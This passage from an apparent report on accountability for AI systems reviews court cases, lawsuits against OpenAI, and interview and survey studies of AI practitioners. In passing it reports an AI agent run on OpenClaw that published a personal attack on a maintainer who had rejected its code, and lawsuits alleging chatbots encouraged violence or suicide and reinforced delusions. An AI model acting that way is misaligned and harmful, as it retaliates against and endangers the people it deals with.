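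Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. If another company had supplied it, Air Canada could still try to recover the money from that company under the tribunal's decision. The decision does not bind other courts, but lawyers often cite it because the airline's defence was unusual.

### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

The Houston school district bought its teacher ratings from the software company SAS. The company's statistical model, EVAAS, compared the test results of each teacher's pupils with the progress of pupils elsewhere in Texas, and placed the teacher in one of five levels from "well above" to "well below" average. The district used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated the equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers could not check their scores.

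In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued the district, but not SAS. They argued that the district had violated their right to due process, a constitutional guarantee that public bodies will not take away someone's job or property without a fair procedure. In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected the teachers' other main claims but ruled that this one could go to trial. He wrote that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

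The district had admitted that anything from a typing mistake to a bug could produce a wrong score. It also declined to correct individual scores promptly, because the model calculated all of them together. Each teacher's score depended on the accuracy of data about thousands of colleagues. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

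A SHAP chart might have told a teacher that her pupils' reading results had lowered her score, but she would still have had to trust that SAS had entered the results correctly and that its program did what the company described. The teachers' expert testified that nobody could check the scores without the equations, code and assumptions. The teachers needed to be able to repeat the calculation, which the rerun made possible in the hypothetical insulin case.

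Smith suggested that when a public body makes such important decisions with a secret formula, the proper remedy is to stop the policy and leave the secrets alone, and he did not order SAS to reveal them. The consequences of secrecy therefore fell on the district, which had chosen to buy a product it could not explain. The two sides settled later in 2017 without a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

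The ruling is narrower than its reputation. Due process protects people against public bodies, so the refused loan applicant could not use it against a private lender. The judge also did not find that any of the scores were wrong, so teachers who had lost their jobs had no court finding that they were good teachers.

### Job applicants against Workday

SAS, the software vendor in the Houston case, was not a defendant, but the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* sued the vendor and none of the employers that had rejected them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). He sued in February 2023.

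Federal laws against workplace discrimination apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor could be an agent if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because it would have no part in the decision.

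Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Mobley did not have access to the software, so his lawyers had to rely on evidence from outside it. According to the *Mobley v. Workday* order (2024), they quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied. The timing is a good reason to suspect that no person had read the application. But it does not prove that Workday's AI rejected him, since an employer could have set up an automatic rejection for anyone who lacked a required qualification.

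In May 2025 Lin allowed lawyers to notify applicants over forty nationwide that they could join the age claim. In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. She also dismissed some other claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. In June she let the rewritten claims go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of these is that the software may penalise signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

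More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider group claims that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and argues that each employer chose whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

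Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence, with or without AI. The useful comparison would be how often each group rejected older applicants. Workday's better point is that the data exchanged in the case does not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

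An explanation of an individual score, such as a SHAP chart, might show that a gap in employment had lowered one applicant's score, which would support the disability claim. It could not establish that older people got lower scores overall, so the plaintiffs also need a record of each applicant's score and age.

Chang thinks the agent theory is sound and argues that it should also cover vendors whose software only makes recommendations, if recruiters almost never override them. That seems right as a matter of control, because a recruiter who approves every recommendation isn't making much of a decision. It would also give both employers and vendors a reason to keep records of overrides, since frequent overrides could help show that the employer's staff think for themselves and that the vendor was not the one deciding.

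In January 2026, another group of applicants sued Eightfold, a company that ranks job candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them from outside sources without their knowledge or consent. If the court agrees that these are consumer reports, applicants could ask to see them and dispute mistakes without having to prove discrimination, much as the loan applicant can dispute the late payments in her credit file.

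### Healthcare lawsuits and reported harms

Disputes become famous because they are unusual, so collections of cases are a useful check on them. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) searched two databases of American health litigation and a public database of AI incidents. They selected 31 entries in which an AI system affected patients and did something that overlapped with a doctor's work. Twelve were lawsuits and 19 were harms people reported between 2021 and 2024, such as a tool that gave poor treatment advice. With a doctor on their team, they listed ten kinds of task that doctors perform and matched each entry to at least one.

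Eleven of the 12 lawsuits concerned decisions about what care a patient needs, but doctors had not used the AI in any of them. Several American states, including Arkansas and Idaho, had used software to cut or reallocate benefits for disabled people, and health insurers had used it to refuse to pay for treatment. In some of the best-known cases, an insurer predicted how quickly elderly patients would recover and stopped paying on that basis, even when doctors had documented that the patients needed more time.

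None of the 12 lawsuits was a malpractice claim against a doctor, although much of the research on explainable AI in medicine aims to help doctors judge a model's advice and avoid being sued for following it. Mansi and Riedl conclude that explanations for doctors are important but will not prevent harms that happen elsewhere. For example, a SHAP chart explaining a hospital's model does not help a patient whose insurer uses a different one. Mansi and Riedl want developers to build explanation tools for patients' lawyers, who know how to question a person's reasoning but are less able to question a model's.

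The absence of malpractice claims is weaker evidence than the finding about insurers. Mansi and Riedl suggest that few doctors were using these tools. In one survey, 23% of primary care doctors used AI to support clinical decisions. Patients may never learn that their doctor used AI, and hospitals sometimes withdrew poor tools after doctors complained, before anyone sued. Malpractice claims often settle privately, and a database of AI lawsuits will miss any claim whose papers do not mention AI.

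The numbers are also small. Mansi and Riedl kept duplicate entries when two databases covered the same dispute, and five of the lawsuit entries overlapped, so there were fewer than 12 separate lawsuits. They call the collection a starting point, not a complete list. The collection is good evidence that insurers and states have caused harms that explanations for doctors would not address, but it cannot show what share of all medical AI harms these are.

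Cases against states tended to end sooner than those against insurers. Judges ordered several states to stop using a system and return to their previous one, while private companies often kept using theirs until patients brought class actions. Some states had kept the details of their formulas secret, as SAS did in Houston.

### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of these disputes concerned one kind of decision or one accident, but the lawsuits against OpenAI are much broader. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against the company at that point.

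Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. This is one of the few attempts in these disputes to make a named individual pay, and it targets an executive rather than an engineer or product manager. Five weeks later, the same attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict against Tesla.

On 14 October, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The nine states' claims will therefore go before nine state courts, which may reach different conclusions about much the same facts.

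The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The complaints give examples of chatbots that encouraged violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or reinforced users' delusions. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The EU's new product rules may not cover this kind of harm. Four individuals filed their own lawsuits on the same day, and a mother had sued the day before on behalf of her children and others.

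All of these are allegations from one side, and plaintiffs have a strong incentive to choose the worst examples. The attorneys general of the eight states that filed together agree with each other, but they used the same lawyers and the same text, so their complaint is not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

Whether a company misled people is a different legal question from whether its product was defective. The states can try to prove what OpenAI's staff knew and compare it with what the company told the public. They may not have to explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular user, which would be very hard with a large language model. Internal emails and test results would help them more than any explanation of the model's output.

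### Companies' own words as evidence

The October complaints cite as evidence OpenAI's own admissions about a hack involving its agents. The target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The complaints also rely on whistleblowers, who indicate that the company should have known of the dangers in its products.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies have documented their own foreseeable risks more publicly than any earlier industry. They imagine a lawyer reading a jury the public warnings by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then saying that the companies sold the product to children anyway. In their view, the most honest companies create the most evidence against themselves, and company lawyers will press executives to be less candid.

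The column discusses what might happen in court, but it doesn't separate general warnings about AI from evidence that a company knew of a specific danger. A speech about the dangers of advanced AI does not show that a company knew a certain model would encourage a certain kind of user to harm himself. An internal test that found this, dated a month before the release, would be much more damaging. Like the data scientist's report about the nine-year-old's debts, it would connect a specific danger to people who could have delayed the product.

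VandeHei and Allen also give the companies' likely reply, that they talked about the dangers often because they were trying to reduce them. Jurors may accept this from a company that can show what it changed after each warning, but are less likely to if the records show that the right people received the warnings and did nothing.

Keeping less evidence may not make a defendant safer in court. Tesla's denials about the crash data became part of the case against it, and Houston lost the due process argument because nobody outside SAS could check a score. But missing information can help a defendant, as it may help Workday if nobody can show which applicants its AI scored.

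### Disputes that leave no public result

Tesla usually settles lawsuits over Autopilot before a jury hears them. In September 2026 it settled one over the death of Genesis Mendoza, who died when his Model S hit a fire engine parked across a Californian motorway, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The terms are confidential. Tesla had settled another case, over a pedestrian's death, in June.

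The Benavides figures are public only because that case did not settle. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. The $243 million award and the 33% share of the blame can't be assumed to be typical for a crash of this kind. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so published verdicts may make manufacturers look less responsible than they are. Huge awards have the opposite effect because they get far more attention than cases that companies win. Without the terms of the settlements, nobody can tell which distortion is larger.

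Many harms never lead to a lawsuit. Claims Journal cites experts who suggest that AI hiring tools have led to few lawsuits because applicants often do not know that an employer used one, and because such cases are complicated to bring. Moffatt, unusually, knew exactly what had gone wrong and had a screenshot to prove it. People are more likely to sue when they can see the mistake, so court records probably overrepresent wrong answers from chatbots relative to wrong scores.

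Even a clear judgment shows only how one judge, tribunal or jury divided responsibility on the evidence presented. Another jury might have blamed Tesla for 10% of the Key Largo crash, or for 60%. A court hears each case once, but researchers can study this variation by giving the same facts to many mock jurors.

None of the five cases had a data scientist or product manager as a defendant, which fits the general rule that claimants sue companies. The only person punished was Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. The people who built these systems may still have suffered consequences that court records would not mention, because a company can privately dismiss an engineer or deny a product manager a promotion.

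## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI products

Many data scientists and product managers have told researchers who they think should be responsible for what they build. Most name someone else, and whom they name depends largely on their own job.

### Product managers who uphold other people's rules

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 product managers about generative AI. All were in the United States, and most worked at technology companies. The managers saw their job as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, which Smith and colleagues call being a "guardrail". Engineers and ethics staff often describe product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a harmful product from shipping, but the managers thought they had less power than that.

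Some managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling the ethical questions. One, whom the paper calls Peter, said that many teams deal with a product before launch, so "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could act. Peter's colleagues may have approved the product, but if they assumed that he had, nobody has checked it for ethical problems.

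Another manager, Jae, blamed the way companies reward people. Promotions depend on shipping products, so a manager who holds a product back over a vague worry may not get promoted.

A third, Michael, described a tool that makes it harder to pass a problem along. Product managers enter every dataset they want to use, with its licence terms and origin. After approval, the entry's number goes into the product's record, where security, compliance and accounting staff can look it up. In the loan case, a record like this would show who accepted the bureau's payment data and on what terms.

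Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, and 38% had asked about the limitations of a model or its data. About 30% used explainability methods, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. One in five had done none of the eight things on the survey's list. Only about half the respondents described themselves as product managers. Using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify for the survey, so the 47% could include people who only kept customers' names out of ChatGPT.

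In the survey, 77% of respondents found it unclear what responsibility looks like, and 27% ticked "none" on the same list of challenges. These shares add up to 104%, so either at least a dozen people ticked both or the table contains an error.

The study found that one practice, adversarial testing, was fourteen times more likely when a company had a policy on generative AI. The abstract instead says that leadership commitment and company principles made some practices up to fourteen times more likely. For leadership commitment, the figures range from 1.94 to 4.42 across the eight practices.

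All of these figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate how much more common a practice becomes. If a share $p$ of people do something, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Suppose that 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing. An odds ratio of 14.44 then gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 14.44\approx 0.76,\qquad \frac{0.76}{1+0.76}\approx 0.43$$

so 43% of people at companies with a policy would do it. That is between eight and nine times as many, which is still a very large difference. But the policy may not have caused it. A company that takes the trouble to write a policy is probably also willing to pay for testers, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle why some of the figures are so much larger than others.

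In the survey, clear incentives from the company had a statistically significant link with audits, bias tests and adversarial tests, which need money, specialists and a senior manager's approval. They had no such link with protecting private data or documenting models, which one person can do alone. A product manager who never ordered an audit may therefore have lacked the control that Matthias considers necessary for responsibility. That excuse is weaker for a manager who never asked where the data came from, because asking doesn't require anyone else's approval.

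Smith and colleagues warn against concluding that product managers should bear less responsibility. Their interviewees may be more conscientious than most, because people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI tend to care about it. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to its staff and partners, with an assurance that it would not see the answers.

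Product managers can feel strongly responsible for their own work. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 of them at Microsoft and interviewed 15. The managers' sense of responsibility for a task's quality or consequences influenced whether they gave it to an AI tool. The paper's full title includes the principle "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". But a manager could refuse to let a chatbot write an important report and still assume, like Peter, that somebody else had checked the product.

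### The claim that nobody can be held to account

Smith and colleagues think companies could fix much of this with better leadership and incentives. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort".

Nguyen and colleagues reached this view by analysing 15 academic papers and 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. The researchers sorted the obstacles to accountability into nine categories containing 20 themes, and counted the passages that supported each theme. These six themes came up most in the interviews:

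| Obstacle | Passages in the papers | Passages in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and rules are unclear or disputed | 18 | 38 |
| Responsibility is spread across several companies | 24 | 24 |
| Responsibility is spread within one company | 25 | 23 |
| Practitioners do not know or use the standards that exist | 0 | 20 |
| Companies put profit or speed first | 23 | 20 |
| Nobody can see how the system reaches its output | 54 | 16 |

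Opacity is the most common theme in the papers but only the sixth most common in the interviews. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the counts measure how much material supports a theme, not how common the problem is. They found the papers by searching for words such as "unaccountable", and did not design the interviews to cover every theme. Even so, the professionals brought up unclear rules more than twice as often as opaque systems, and better explanations would remove only one of the obstacles they complained about.

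The claim that no effort can succeed is partly true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to arrangements in which no available actor can justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They count a new law that makes somebody answerable as a change in the arrangement rather than a success within it, so no evidence could refute the claim in that form.

Their discussion of how to remove the obstacles is more useful and less pessimistic. When responsibility is spread among a company's staff, the company can allocate it clearly and keep track of who does what. Other obstacles require new rules, such as penalties larger than the profit from ignoring the old ones, and the companies that benefit from those obstacles will resist the new rules. Only the software itself cannot be held accountable, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse.

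Even then, a court can make a company pay, as a tribunal did with Air Canada over its chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the law can hold people liable regardless of fault.

Nguyen and colleagues also turned their themes into 20 questions, each checking for one condition, and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One such agent had published a personal attack on a software library's maintainer, who had rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions. Three of these would apply to any AI system, because they concern whether it is a legal person, resembles a natural person, or can learn from consequences. The unidentified operator is a more serious problem, but requiring agents to be registered could largely solve it.

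### Engineers who build one part

Earlier interviews suggest how responsibility gets lost between companies. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Programmers usually build large programs from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside, and Widder and Nafus found that engineers tended to think about responsibility in the same way. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but thought preventing it was almost always the job of someone outside their team.

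People who made general-purpose tools saw too many possible uses to worry about any one of them. One said "I didn't make the gun", comparing the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels.

One engineer, who had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. He was also not worried about biased translations, because he thought any engineer who used his work would know about bias. He believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

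Widder and Nafus did not think the interviewee was making excuses. He began the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to help with ethics research. He was probably sincere, but he had chosen the framework and published the result. The data scientist in the loan case could say much the same about the bureau's payment records, which somebody else collected and the lender would use.

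Engineers closer to the final product could see its effects more clearly, but their companies often kept them away from the people who used it. One technical lead, whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients, described its program managers as a "buffer" between the engineers and the users. He welcomed this because it let him concentrate on the code. The company vetted its customers, so it had more control over who used its software than the maker of a free tool has.

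How companies organised work reinforced these attitudes. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so it was not part of his work. Some companies gave ethics tasks to contractors or low-status staff. At another company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and an engineer who agreed with the decision learned of it from an announcement.

Some engineers did act on their objections. One woman watched video from a garment factory whose owner wanted software to track workers who were there from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the software would report them for taking a break. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client left. This probably spared the workers some surveillance, but the team never told the client why, and another supplier could have taken the job without learning of the objection.

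Two other studies of the period support parts of this account. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia. Widder and Nafus cite the paper for a similar finding, that engineers leave business relationships out of what they consider their work. In *This is Just a Prototype*, a study of start-up-like software projects, developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but these did not affect how they worked.

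Responsibility can get lost over time as well as between modules. At one multinational technology company where researchers interviewed staff in 2020 and 2021, the business and its AI products kept changing, and engineers had little incentive to do the dull maintenance the products needed. In the loan case, the data scientist might leave a year after the release. Her successor would inherit her definition of default and might never question it.

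### Leaving the last word to the user

Staff at small companies have fewer other teams to blame when a system fails. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 practitioners, many of them executives or heads of technology, at start-ups, less prominent companies and a city government. Interviewees at nearly every organisation worried about releasing a biased model. But five interviewees thought they could safely use a flawed model because a person would make the final decision and could overrule it.

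Hopkins and Booth call this "deferred responsibility" and find it troubling, because people often follow a model's advice even when they would have done better alone. One interviewee, a senior data scientist at a company that made diagnostic tools for pets, shared this worry. The company was working with designers to make the model's uncertainty more obvious to users.

The chief operating officer of a small healthcare start-up considered the model's blind spots "low risk", since a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth write that the patient might not agree. The start-up did, however, teach healthcare workers how to read the model's confidence scores.

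This kind of deferral helps create the moral crumple zones that Elish described. The developer releases an imperfect model because the loan officer can overrule it, and the loan officer's employer then blames her for not overruling it.

### Departments that want another department to do it

Departments within companies that buy AI systems have similar arguments. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK, most of them at companies that sell software or run social media. Some reported that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance, thought another department should do it, and regarded the paperwork as a distraction from their main work.

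Ten of the 15 participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three said the company that provides an AI system is accountable for it, which is roughly the position of the EU's AI Act. Others thought it was unclear who is accountable because so many companies contribute data and components. Staff in marketing and business development tended to name outside suppliers or the compliance department, while technical staff talked more about weaknesses in the systems. Ten participants said they had to take their suppliers' compliance on faith, and some thought even visiting a supplier could not confirm it.

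Some companies had set up committees with members from several departments. These committees may help compliance staff learn what the technical teams are doing. They may also become one more group that everyone relies on to handle problems, unless they name a person who must act on each one.

One senior data analyst described who decides how much bias to accept in finance and insurance models, where reducing bias can also reduce profit. The choice is usually about which inputs the model uses. Analysts present senior leaders with several options, and the leaders choose mainly on profit. Responsibility was not hard to locate in this case, because the analysts told the leaders about the bias and the leaders had the power to reduce it.

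The sample included no machine learning engineers, and McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks. The study is better evidence of how buyers and managers see the problem than of how developers do.

### Who names whom

Each group tends to name somebody whose work comes before or after its own.

| Who is speaking | Whom they tend to name | Source |
|---|---|---|
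| Engineers who build tools and components | The client who puts the finished system to use, or the people who wrote the underlying code | Widder and Nafus |
| Product managers | Senior leaders and specialist teams | Smith and colleagues |
| Some executives and technical heads at smaller organisations | The expert or user who makes the final decision | Hopkins and Booth |
| Marketing and business staff | Outside suppliers and compliance departments | McCormack and colleagues |

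Smith and colleagues ask who is ultimately responsible if engineers look to product managers to take responsibility, and product managers look to the managers above them. Some of the people Hopkins and Booth had interviewed near the top of smaller organisations looked to the user. If McCormack and colleagues' interviewees are typical, the user's company may trust the supplier. Responsibility could therefore return to the company that built the system.

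However, no study interviewed people in every role on the same product. The interviews took place in different years and countries, at companies that made very different products. A start-up's chief executive cannot assume that another department is handling the problem, because there may not be one. Two people can also hold each other responsible and both be right. In the loan case, the lender should have tested the model on car loans, and the developer should have asked what the lender wanted it for.

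The samples are too small to show how common these attitudes are. For example, if three people out of 15 hold AI providers accountable, that doesn't show that a fifth of the industry does. But engineers, managers and executives in several countries gave similar answers between 2020 and 2026, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one unusual workplace. It may also reflect a real difficulty in assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals for *Method, Mind, and Morality* and list this among the four main challenges people face in making sense of AI.

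Self-reports are also hard to verify, and more interviews would not fix that. Someone who tells a researcher "my managers decide" may be describing the company accurately, avoiding embarrassment, or both. Ulloa and colleagues could compare what Microsoft's product managers said about their use of AI tools with the company's own usage data, but researchers have no such data on how responsible people feel. They could study behavior instead, such as how often a product manager delays a release after a warning, but companies rarely give outsiders those records.

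### What outside experts think

Experts who judge the industry as a whole put more responsibility on the companies at the start of the chain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to survey 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). They gave their ratings anonymously over three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings.

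Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of the risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI systems mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that holding them responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

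Widder and Nafus's engineers concluded that because a general-purpose tool has countless uses, they could not control what people did with it. Many of the experts concluded from the same fact that the tool's maker is best placed to act, because correcting the tool once can prevent harm in many later products.

Which of them is right depends on the harm. A developer can train a language model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, and every company that uses the model will benefit until somebody finds a way around the refusal. But the maker of the general software for building random forests could not have prevented the lender's mistake of applying a credit-card model to car loans.

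The ratings also don't measure blame, because Saeri and colleagues combined three things in one score: whether a group ought to lead efforts against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator could get a 5 for its powers alone. The experts were thinking about who should prevent harm over the next five years, while the interviewees were often discussing who should answer for a particular product.

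None of the seven groups is a job inside a company, so a data scientist who blames the product manager and an expert who blames the developer may be talking about the same firm. A regulator can use the experts' answer to choose which company to start with, but the company still has to decide which of its employees must act.

The panel may have over-represented people who worry about AI risk, since it gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

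### Whether explanations relieve anyone of responsibility

Practitioners in these studies mostly discuss tools such as SHAP and LIME in terms of trust. Some of McCormack and colleagues' participants had found that managers accepted a model's results more readily after seeing how it worked. One participant described using SHAP and LIME for this purpose. Another said their company had explanations of its models but did not share them with its platform's users.

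Hopkins and Booth's interviewees were less enthusiastic about explanations. A consulting company used Shapley values to win its customers' trust, although the customers did not know how to interpret them. The pet-diagnostics company tried LIME and found that it did not help its users. Several other interviewees preferred to try different inputs and look at the outputs. The healthcare executive considered explanations unnecessary because the product only supported a human who made the diagnosis.

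That last remark comes closest to the idea that practitioners feel relieved of responsibility, but the executive took reassurance from the human, not from an explanation. In the other remarks, nobody says that an explanation made them feel less responsible. Hopkins and Booth infer that practitioners feel little duty to consider harm when they think the risk is low, and that relying on a human to make the final decision makes this worse. Their inference is plausible given what people told them, but it concerns human oversight, and they do not extend it to SHAP charts.

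Smith and colleagues, by contrast, argue that product managers struggle to justify their decisions when they lack the tools to interpret a system's output. If so, a good explanation would help a manager answer for a product and make it harder to plead ignorance. The researchers' survey found that 30% of respondents used explainability methods, but it cannot test this inference because it did not compare whether those respondents felt more or less responsible than the others.

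Practitioners may need the means to act on problems more than they need knowledge about them. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers in several industries could readily identify problems such as unfair decisions and systems that are hard to explain, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to address them. An explanation gives these engineers more detail about problems they already know about. It would help them most if it persuaded someone with authority to act.

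An explanation could also let people who build AI products pass responsibility to each other. Suppose the data scientist in the loan case shows the product manager a SHAP chart, and the product manager approves the model. The data scientist may feel that the decision is now the product manager's, who may in turn feel reassured that an expert has vouched for the model. Or the chart may reveal the nine-year-old's debts and leave both of them more worried. A researcher could test this by asking each of them separately, before and after the meeting, who would be responsible for a wrongly refused loan.

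## Tests of explanation tools and of the developers who use them

The product manager can learn about the nine-year-old's debts from a SHAP chart only if the data scientist reads it correctly and explains it clearly. Researchers have tested both skills, and most participants did badly. The explanation methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

### Developers who write for nurses and patients

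In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students to explain a medical device to the people who would use it. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and 63% had worked, interned or done research as data scientists. Nahar and colleagues consider the students typical of people early in their careers.

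The hypothetical device would photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and grade damage to the retina (diabetic retinopathy) from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. The students received real eye images, a trained neural network, and made-up ages and genders for the patients. They had about eight hours to write web pages giving general information about the system, such as a handbook for nurses, and web pages explaining one result, such as a handout for a patient. Their earlier training consisted of 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab, and focused on tools such as LIME.

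The students also had to follow a written policy. In the first experiment, Nahar and colleagues randomly gave 124 students one of six versions, which combined a short or long text with one of two purposes (helping people work with the AI, or preserving their dignity) or no purpose. The short text was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain language, the name of whoever is responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long text added specific demands, including evidence of accuracy, the system's limitations, the personal data it used and a way to report harm. It also required language that an American eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, could read. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

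In the second experiment, all 70 students in a later class received the long list of demands. They had instructions to write for nurses and patients, and their grades depended on compliance.

The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Students in all six groups tended to report the model's accuracy, which only the long version required, but rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, as both versions required. Grading helped more, and the second class complied better with most requirements, but only 20% of the students listed the personal data the system used, and 47% gave a proper way to report misuse or harm. Some told users to report problems without saying where.

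No explanation met every requirement, and only four of the patient explanations passed the reading test. Nahar and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

This is a harsh test for a medical handout. "Your eye scan shows signs of diabetic retinopathy" has 8 words and 15 syllables, which gives a grade of about 9.7, so it would fail, though many people with diabetes could probably follow it.

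But Nahar and colleagues also judged whether the intended readers could understand and use each explanation, and most explanations failed that test too.

| Problem | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Even an expert could not reasonably interpret the explanation | 7% of explanations of one result, 12% of general ones |
| The reader would need to know about machine learning | 88% of all explanations |
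| A patient would need medical knowledge | 22% of explanations of one result |
| The explanation ignored how people would use the device | 66% of students |

One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed a patient's result to "image_embedding_973", a quantity inside the model that means nothing to a patient. Almost half of the explanations of one result highlighted parts of the eye without saying why they mattered. A much better handout said that the scan showed a serious condition that could cause blindness, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently.

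Grading clearly reduced only the last problem in the table, mainly in the general explanations. Students had to think about more than the model to get marks for describing harms and how to report them. Students in the first experiment often claimed to have complied when they plainly had not. One of them argued that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of documentation.

Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations, which no nurse or patient read, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of these devices may have made them more critical than ordinary users. Unlike staff at a medical company, the students had no doctors to consult. Students were not randomly assigned to the two classes, and the second class also knew from the start whom to write for. These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but they do little to justify offering a list of pixel values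 as an explanation.

Explanations like these could also shift blame unfairly. Some students reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients without telling nurses which patients needed extra care. If a nurse relied on a wrong result for someone in one of those groups, the company could say the handbook had warned her, even though the figures alone did not give her the knowledge that would make it fair to hold her responsible.

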